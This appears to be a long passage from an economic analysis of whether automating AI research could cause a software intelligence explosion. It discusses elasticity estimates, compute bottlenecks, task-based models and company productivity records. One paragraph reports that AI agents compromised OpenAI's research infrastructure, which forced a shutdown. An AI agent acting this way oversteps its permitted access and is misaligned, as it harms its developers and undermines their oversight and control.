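Researchers at Epoch AI used a ρ of about −0.4 to argue that a software explosion would peter out before efficiency rose tenfold. They took the figure from a study of American manufacturing that estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, but thinks these are only weak evidence about AI research.

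Part of the objection is that the economic studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Economists also chose the formula largely for its mathematical convenience. These are good reasons to distrust both a precise ceiling of sixfold and, equally, the absence of any ceiling under Cobb–Douglas.

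Most of the studies also measure what happens to output within a year or so. Over longer periods, companies find new ways to use a plentiful input, and estimates of ρ tend to be higher. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks. But they might need experiments to find out which new ways of working succeed, and those experiments would use scarce computing power.

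Factories also add labour mainly by hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers could become faster and more able as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could barely speed up progress that much. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but their median is hard to reconcile with the manufacturing figure.

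Davidson finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible for AI, and a ceiling below 30-fold somewhat implausible. With abundant labour, a laboratory could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of its software. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. This argument is mainly an intuition about how much unlimited labour would help, which is the point in dispute. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

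Chan and colleagues argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, so a larger workforce could speed it up a great deal. But under the formula, cutting labour can slow progress a lot even if adding labour speeds it up only a little. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, a tenth of the labour would make progress four times slower, while ten times the labour would make it only 2.4 times faster.

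Davidson also points out that the formula treats AI research as a single process that stalls when one input runs short. In practice, developers can improve systems in several ways, such as building better software tools around a model or generating better training data, and they could choose whichever needed the least compute. But for the explosion to continue, at least one such method would have to keep yielding gains after the easiest gains were gone.

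Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute seldom matters much until late in an explosion. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that efficiency gains equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute could happen within a year on existing hardware.

### Cheaper experiments

Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new technique halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a fixed stock of computers can run twice as many experiments on such models. If the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers that the computers can run both rise in proportion to software efficiency, research input does too, whatever the value of σ. The threshold is then r = 1 again, with no correction for compute.

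Sceptics answer that a laboratory trying to improve its best model may learn little from experiments on models as weak as those of five years ago. Suppose that useful experiments each need a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. Halving the compute needed for a given ability then lets the laboratory train a better model with the same compute. The models in its useful experiments improve too, but the number of those experiments it can run stays the same.

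Davidson replies that the number of such near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing. If these experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed. But this argument is about the whole field, and an individual laboratory could have kept its number of experiments constant by spending more. The laboratories with the largest budgets may have produced much of the progress.

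The history of computing power counts against a strong bottleneck in *raw* compute. The formula is symmetrical, so a shortage of labour should eventually make extra compute nearly useless. A reasonable guess is that since 2012 experiment compute has grown by eight orders of magnitude and the effective workforce by three or four. On those figures, if ρ were −0.4 and the inputs had mattered equally in 2012, doubling compute today would speed up progress by only about 1%, and laboratories should be spending less than 3% of their research budgets on it. They spend most of their budgets on it. This objection does not apply to a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less.

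### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested both versions. They collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year.

Their method relies on prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses more compute per researcher, and the size of the shift depends on how easily one replaces the other. In logarithms,

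log(compute per researcher) = σ · log(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the price of labour relative to compute doubles and compute per researcher quadruples, σ is 2. Fitting this equation gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that σ, labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and fixed hardware would not prevent an explosion.

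In the second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could run. This adds the size of the laboratory's training runs to the equation. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

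The results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Spending a growing share on experiments as their price rises suggests that laboratories have no good substitute for them.

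Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with other choices of data and method.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all their results as qualitatively similar, but with different compute prices the baseline σ falls just below 1. With a σ of 0.89, the formula gives a ceiling on research input, although with equal weights that ceiling is high, at about 300-fold. The estimate for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1. The case for strong substitution therefore depends a good deal on the early years and on how they priced compute.

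A more serious weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute. They assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments implies a ratio of research to training compute of nine to one instead of one to three, partly because it counts many training runs as experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

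That assumption is a particular problem for the second version because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every observation. They are therefore trying to measure the effect of an input that doesn't vary in their data. They also argue that the baseline must be wrong if adding the size of training runs changes its σ. But their figure for research compute is the size of training runs divided by three, so adding that size to the equation would change the result whichever version was right.

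The extreme result is also hard to reconcile with history, so a σ somewhat below 1 is more plausible. If σ were 0 and the number of experiments had stayed constant, research input would not have grown since 2014, despite the hiring. Steady exponential progress would then require a β of about 0, meaning that ideas had not become harder to find.

Both versions have other problems. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The training figures come from a list of notable published models and miss most of the computing. They imply that OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million to rent, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Laboratories also bought more compute for reasons other than price, such as the discovery that larger models work better,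 and the baseline counts some of that growth as substitution.

Whitfill and Wu call these findings inconclusive in later work with Cunningham. Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier found a σ very close to 1 for computer vision. Their estimates come from differences between research projects, not between companies' budgets, so they provide some independent support for the Cobb–Douglas correction. But they give little evidence about what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold while compute stayed the same.

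### How well small experiments predict large ones

The choice between the two versions depends on how large experiments have to be. If a test a thousandth the size of the largest model is as informative as a full-sized one, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu show that a constant advantage like this, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises research input only once. To avoid a bottleneck on fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep learning as much from experiments that shrink relative to the best model they could train.

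The required r depends on how quickly they could do this. In the table below, the AI workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency, and β is positive.

| Increase in useful experiments per doubling of efficiency | Threshold with Cobb–Douglas (w = 2/3) | Threshold if σ is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | r > 3 | No r is high enough |
| 41% | r > 1.5 | r > 2 |
| 100% | r > 1 | r > 1 |

Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small language models, using scaling laws (equations that predict a model's performance from its size, data and training compute). But a single small test can miss the value of techniques, such as the transformer, that save more compute at larger scales.

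Testing at several small sizes partly solves this problem, because researchers can see whether an advantage grows with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used this method for the transformer, although nobody has checked the extrapolation by training a comparably large model of the older type. The method fails for a technique that has no effect below a certain size. More research, including work by AI researchers, might produce better ways of predicting results at large sizes from results at small ones, but no published estimate shows how quickly such predictions have been improving.

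## When AI does only part of the research

The threshold of r = 1 assumes that AI does all the research. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, even at Anthropic AI did only about a quarter of the R&D work on its own in August 2026. As long as people have to do the rest, they can hold back progress just as a fixed supply of experiment compute can.

If AI does a fixed share f of the research, and extra AI labour can make up for any shortage of people, as under Cobb–Douglas, the threshold for r rises to 1/f. For example, r must exceed 2 if AI does half of the research. If AI labour replaces people less easily (σ below 1), no r is high enough, because people eventually become a bottleneck. Progress can then keep accelerating only if the share of research that needs people keeps shrinking.

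Benjamin Jones (2025), not the economist behind the Jones law of motion, models research in any field using the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, uses similar quantities to work out when software progress would explode before AI can do everything.

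### Research as a set of tasks

The usual equation adds up research labour as if it were all of one kind. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many different tasks. People can do all of them, but AI can do only some. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much useful work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Efficiency multiplied by the fixed stock of computers gives the amount of AI labour.

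These definitions differ from the everyday ones. If a new system writes better code at the same cost, the gain counts as efficiency, because AI could already write code. Many weak workers can therefore replace a strong one within each task, but not across research as a whole, because no amount of AI labour helps with a task that AI cannot do.

The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61 in the main calculation. The developer assigns people and computers to tasks to get the most research done. The table applies the model's formula to a few cases and gives total research output as a multiple of what the people would produce alone.

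| AI labour, relative to human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, extra AI labour soon stops helping, and research output stays below six times its original level. If there is only ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because people and AI together supply 11 times as much labour as people alone in both cases.

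### Two conditions instead of one

Suppose that a 1% rise in software efficiency, A, raises the amount of AI labour by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Tadepalli shows that growth is hyperbolic only if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

For each doubling of cumulative research, efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling in the last row of the table doubles. Dividing by 1−σ accounts for how far plentiful AI labour on other tasks can make up for scarce human labour. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no ceiling and the capability condition would always hold.

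The conditions follow from the Jones law. In the long run, research output grows as A^φ, where φ is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ), and growth accelerates if φλ is greater than β. This is the same correction as for a workforce that doesn't grow in step with efficiency. If A measures savings in inference, η is 1 and efficiency returns are r. An r above 1 is therefore still necessary in this model but no longer sufficient.

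Efficiency gains alone don't produce hyperbolic growth because of what economists call the Baumol effect. When some activities become much more productive and others don't, the unimproved ones take up a growing share of total cost and eventually limit overall growth. Capability gains alone aren't enough either, because they only spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

A large temporary speed-up is still possible if one condition fails. With 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 50% to 99% would increase research output about 165-fold without any gain in efficiency. Progress could accelerate sharply during that change and slow down only afterwards.

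### Time horizons as a measure of capability

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its model development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but released only the totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates capability from the length of tasks AI can complete.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system may finish much faster. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 to over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Among the leading systems since 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days, with a 95% range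 of 107 to 161.

Tadepalli estimates the share of research that AI can do from its horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that are longer. The estimate also depends on how much research time goes into long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that above four hours, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto tail. For METR's tasks, k = 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

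Part of the growth in horizons came from larger training runs, which would stop growing on fixed hardware. Tadepalli attributes just under 46% to software. At 131 days per doubling, horizons grew by 1.93 log points a year, and laboratory staff grew by 0.86, so

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Each doubling of cumulative research would cut the human share of tasks to about two fifths of its previous size and raise the ceiling on research output 11-fold.

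The weakest input is k. Tadepalli estimates it from only 15 tasks, none of which took people longer than 18.5 hours, while a research project can take months. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Tadepalli also fits GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and gets 1.34. That figure describes the number of tasks, and for a Pareto distribution the figure for working hours is lower by 1, or about 0.34, which would put capability returns at 0.9. Few of those occupations resemble AI research, and the fit depends heavily on the longest task in the set, so 0.9 is not a better estimate than 3.45, but it does show how much the result depends on the supply of very long tasks.

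The horizon trend is also uncertain. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. METR had human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.

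Real systems don't have a clean cut-off in task length either. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to score automatically, unlike much real work. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

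If some short tasks always need people, the human share stops shrinking and growth cannot be hyperbolic. But this limit may matter only very late. In the table, research output can rise 134,000-fold if the permanent human share is 1%, but only 366-fold if it is 10%.

As a rough check, Anthropic's totals show the human share of the work falling from 99% to 74% between March and August 2026. That is a decline of 0.70 log points a year, compared with the 2.5 implied by METR's horizons and a k of 1.31. With the other inputs unchanged, capability returns would be about 0.95. The record covers only five months at one company, and the pace may have been picking up. A company may also take time to hand over work that AI can already do. Still, this is the closest thing to a direct measurement, and it leaves much less room above the threshold than 3.45 does.

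### Both conditions hold in about half the simulations

Tadepalli's central estimate of r for language models is based on efficiency returns and equals 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. The resulting 95% intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns.

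| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The median capability return in these draws is 2.01, below the 3.45 in the main calculation, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their main values than above them. Each condition holds in more than half of the draws, but the lower of the two returns in each draw has a median of 0.99.

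The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, using input ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. That evidence is noisy and comes from past AI development, and Tadepalli does not offer the figure as the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the variance in whether a draw produces an explosion. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest depends on how efficiency progress combines with them.

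Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws. But the GDPval and Anthropic figures both put capability returns slightly below 1.07. In the simulation, k explains only 2% of the variance, partly because its value never falls below 0.52.

The model leaves out experiment compute, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. It also leaves out how better choices about which research to pursue could make all the other work more productive, which makes an explosion look less likely than it should. If AI became better than any person at making these choices, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on that one task. The model also never reaches full automation. If AI took over the last human task, the capability condition would no longer apply, leaving only the efficiency condition.

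### How much research effort a better model adds

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to describe individual tasks. Their condition for acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(return to R&D) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The return to R&D is r, counting people, experiment compute and inference compute as research input. φ is the product of the other two quantities, so the condition is again r > 1/φ. But φ now describes research as laboratories do it today, when a more capable model adds to people's work instead of replacing them all.

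They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Each doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that efficiency and research input have both grown threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. For progress to accelerate, a 4.5-point gain must then double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

The best available comparison falls short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which puts φ at about 0.56. r would then have to exceed about 1.8 instead of 1.

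Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work. If labour accounts for a third of the weight in research and experiment compute for the rest, research effort rose only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to have risen over time, so an average over 16 points probably understates its current value. If the whole fourfold gain came with the most recent eight points, it would amount to 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

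The threshold depends on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's best guess, while research input still grows threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the observed 9% would be enough. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

φ can also be estimated from research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues cite data implying that one point on the index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. If AI labour were the only research input, φ would be between about 1, which Chan and colleagues assume, and about 2, which Forethought assumes. But these values must be multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. With r at 1, hyperbolic growth would require that share to exceed about half even at the upper value, and no share would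 be large enough at the lower value. No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI has reported only that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of software research. Suppose a training program spends half its computing on each of two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. However much that step improves, the program can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the unimproved part uses most of the computing. They think AI will help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing models cheaper to run, and less with new designs.

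### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of fixed hardware. They study a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

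Their condition uses a table of elasticities, which measure how strongly progress in each field responds to the level reached in every other field. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. If software is the only field, the condition reduces to r > 1.

A simple case with two fields shows what the network adds. Suppose that the amount of AI labour equals software efficiency multiplied by hardware performance, and that AI does a share f of the research in each field, again under Cobb–Douglas. Leaving out the economic loop, the condition becomes

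f(software) × r(software) + f(hardware) × r(hardware) > 1

If AI does all the research in both software and hardware, and each has an r of 0.6, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could. Automating even a little hardware research can matter, because the returns to it have been so high. If hardware's r is 5, roughly the naive ratio for Moore's law, automating 5% of hardware research contributes 0.25 toward the required total of 1, so software's r has to exceed only 0.75.

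In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that still need people do not change this result if automation advances fast enough, which is the same kind of requirement as Tadepalli's capability condition. But hardware can also grow in the simulation, so the result is not evidence that software progress could accelerate on existing computers.

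## Experiments and laboratory records that would narrow the estimate

Much of the disagreement about r comes from quantities that nobody has measured directly, such as how much research depends on experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose experiments in which researchers control compute, algorithms or training data.

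### Giving research teams different amounts of compute

In one proposed experiment, a laboratory would assign compute budgets to researchers at random and compare how much each improves software efficiency. Random assignment would avoid the endogeneity in historical data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomizing the number of people too.

If doubling a team's compute made its progress 32% faster and doubling its staff made it 15% faster, the Cobb–Douglas exponents would be 0.4 for compute and 0.2 for staff. λ would then be 0.6, and compute would have two thirds of the weight. With OpenAI's past growth rates, the effective return to labour on fixed hardware would be 0.32, the same as the estimate based on spending. If the two results were reversed, compute would have one third of the weight and the effective return would be 0.73. Dividing λ by an estimate of r would give β, which the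 trial wouldn't measure directly, and with it the speed of any acceleration.

The same trial could test whether people can make up for a shortage of compute. If λ is 1 and the production function is Cobb–Douglas with equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the staff makes a team 41% faster, however much compute it has. If ρ is −0.4 instead, doubling the staff makes a normally equipped team 38% faster but a team with a tenth of the compute only 20% faster. A gap of that size would mean labour and compute are poor substitutes. No r would then be high enough for lasting acceleration on fixed hardware, unless experiments came to need less compute.

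Such a trial would be expensive, and teams that share ideas would blur the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, which would be cheaper. It would also allow much larger changes, since a laboratory could give one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another but could hardly do the same with people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But their guesses could hardly settle whether people can replace compute, because the difference they would need to detect is small. In the example with ρ at −0.4, doubling both inputs makes progress 2 times as fast, while multiplying the gains from doubling each input separately gives 1.9.

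A shutdown at OpenAI came close to being an accidental experiment on the effect of compute. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company shut down a service used for training on July 20, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply, for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going. In principle, comparing progress before and after would help to estimate that effect, but the disruption was short and much of the remaining work went into testing security. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, their compute fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed.

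### Testing small-scale findings on larger models

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. Researchers could train models of several sizes with and without each new technique, and record how much compute it saves at each size. The results would help determine how many useful experiments a fixed stock of computers can run as software improves.

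If tests on models of a fixed standard stay informative, r only has to exceed 1. If the test models have to improve in step with the best one, the threshold rises to 3 under Cobb–Douglas with two thirds of the weight on compute, and no r is high enough if σ is below 1.

Researchers could start with smaller models, treating each of several sizes in turn as the "best" model and finding the smallest test that would have identified the right techniques for it. But checking whether the pattern holds for today's leading systems would take a training run as large as theirs, which Ho and Whitfill acknowledge only a few organisations can afford.

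Gains measured in an experiment may not carry over fully to models of commercial size. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI agents recently worked on the problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

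The same tests would show how much past progress depended on growing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of software efficiency and training compute. On fixed hardware, capability stops rising once efficiency reaches the level of compute. An r estimated from the years before that point could be well above 1 without indicating what happens afterwards.

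### Separating better data from better algorithms

To find out how much progress comes from data, researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, in all four combinations. Suppose that new algorithms alone reduce the compute needed for a given score 4-fold, new data alone 5-fold, and both together 20-fold. Data would then account for 54% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the combined gain were much larger than 20-fold, part of it would come from the new algorithms making better use of the new data, and that part could not be credited to either one alone.

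Ho and Whitfill say they might think a software explosion less likely if data turned out to have played a large role in past progress. If people had to keep supplying the data, only the algorithmic part of that progress would carry over to automated research. With data's share at 54%, their r of 0.96 for OpenAI would fall to about 0.44, before the correction for fixed compute. If AI could produce equally useful data, all of the progress would still count, but so would the past cost of data work. Including that cost could lower r by much less.

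The experiment would therefore need a second stage in which AI systems try to create the data. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that AI could keep producing data for later stages of training. A laboratory could test this by comparing successive rounds of AI-made training exercises at equal cost. If each round helped less than the last, r would fall over time.

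### Records that only companies hold

Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They also want data on AI's share of research contributions and on how fast efficiency improves. Existing reporting laws either cover internal AI use inadequately or don't specify what companies must measure.

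A breakdown of research spending by input would settle how much weight each input should have. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold over six months. If this use made up 10% of research spending by the end, it added only about 0.1 log points to research input, because its share was tiny for most of the period. Other inputs growing at 1.1 log points a year would have added about 0.55 over the same six months. Research input would then have grown at about 1.3 log points a year, and r would be about 15% lower than an estimate that ignored AI labour. If this use had reached 50% of spending, the reduction would be much larger.

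Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, and for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers. Records of software efficiency at fixed performance would probably be the most useful, because so much of the uncertainty about an explosion comes from uncertainty about efficiency growth. In their example, the training needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore grew by 0.94 log points a year, doubling about every nine months.

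GPT-2 is an easy target by now, and a single seven-year average isn't enough to estimate λ and β separately. A laboratory could get much better data by choosing several fixed targets, including some hard ones, and measuring every few months how much compute its latest software needs to train and run a model that reaches each one. Together with monthly records of staff and compute, these measurements would give AI research something like Stockfish's series of dated efficiency values.

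### What the first company records measure

So far, companies have mostly published figures on how much AI their researchers use and how much work it does. At Anthropic, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Suppose people moved all the time this saved to the remaining 74% of the work. If every kind of work had to grow in proportion, research would become at most 1.34 times as fast. With the σ of 0.61 from Tadepalli's model, the limit would instead be about 2.1 times.

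These limits leave out work that people still supervise closely but finish faster with AI's help. But AI also does some work that would not otherwise have been done. For example, Anthropic says AI made more than 800 fixes to the company's systems in April 2026, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. If such work counts towards the total, AI's share can rise without an equal gain in research.

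Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic's models were tested on making a small training program run faster, their average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. But the test has a fixed goal and a quick way to check success, so it is close to the best case for AI.

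OpenAI's September report estimates that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents ran, regardless of what they achieved. Experiments per active researcher reached their highest level since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI says its compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

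OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, comes closer to measuring results. Of the tasks given to agents in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help, up from 23% in March. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the rate depends on their choices as well as on the agents' ability. The median researcher's use of AI had reached $2,400 a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in August. An estimate of r should count that spending as research input, which lowers the estimate if the spending grows faster than the efficiency gains it helps to produce.

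### The faster progress of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The test text was OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

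Pretraining loss also falls when developers use more compute, so this is not a sevenfold rise in the growth of software efficiency. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated ideas and use computers it had already bought. If so, the loss would fall quickly for a while and then return to a slower pace, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

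Broader measures don't show the same break. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve problems. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed on trend when the loss did not. METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

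Anthropic's models improved faster on capability tests from late 2025. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. Each company's pace roughly doubled once and then stayed about constant. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that Anthropic's results also fit a jump with the new Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The public data are too sparse to choose between these readings.

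Many forecasters nevertheless expect AI to automate research sooner than they previously thought. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees METR's November assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with compute held fixed, which is the only one of the two conclusions that depends on r.

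### How to tell a one-time gain from a self-sustaining one

Progress can speed up even when r is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues derive how the growth rate itself changes. In terms of the Jones law,

rate of change of log g_A = λ · g_I − β · g_A

where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency and g_I that of research input. Progress accelerates whenever g_I is greater than g_A/r. If r is 0.8 and efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year, research input growing faster than 1.375, or about fourfold a year, is enough. A company that buys computers, hires people and deploys AI agents quickly could reach that rate for a while.

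A one-time gain from automation is harder to recognise. In the table below, efficiency doubles once a year until automation suddenly makes progress four times as fast. The company adds no people or computers after that, and λ is 0.6 throughout.

| What happens after the jump | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Better software adds no further research labour (β = 0.75) | 2.5 | 1.1 |
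| The AI workforce grows with efficiency, r = 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| The AI workforce grows with efficiency, r = 1.25 | 4.6 | 7.6 |

All three cases would look like a dramatic acceleration in the first year. In the second year, the pace would fall back almost to its old level, slow a little, or speed up further. Doubling times that keep getting shorter while people and computers stay constant would be good evidence for an effective r above 1. A single break in the trend followed by a steady new pace wouldn't be good evidence for that, and this is how nostalgebraist describes both companies' records.

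Leading laboratories are unlikely to stop buying computers just to provide this evidence. But with regular efficiency data, researchers could use the equation to subtract the acceleration that growing staff and compute would have produced anyway. They would also have to look within the periods between major changes, such as the arrival of reinforcement learning, because each change can itself produce a jump.

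### Observations that would change one forecaster's mind

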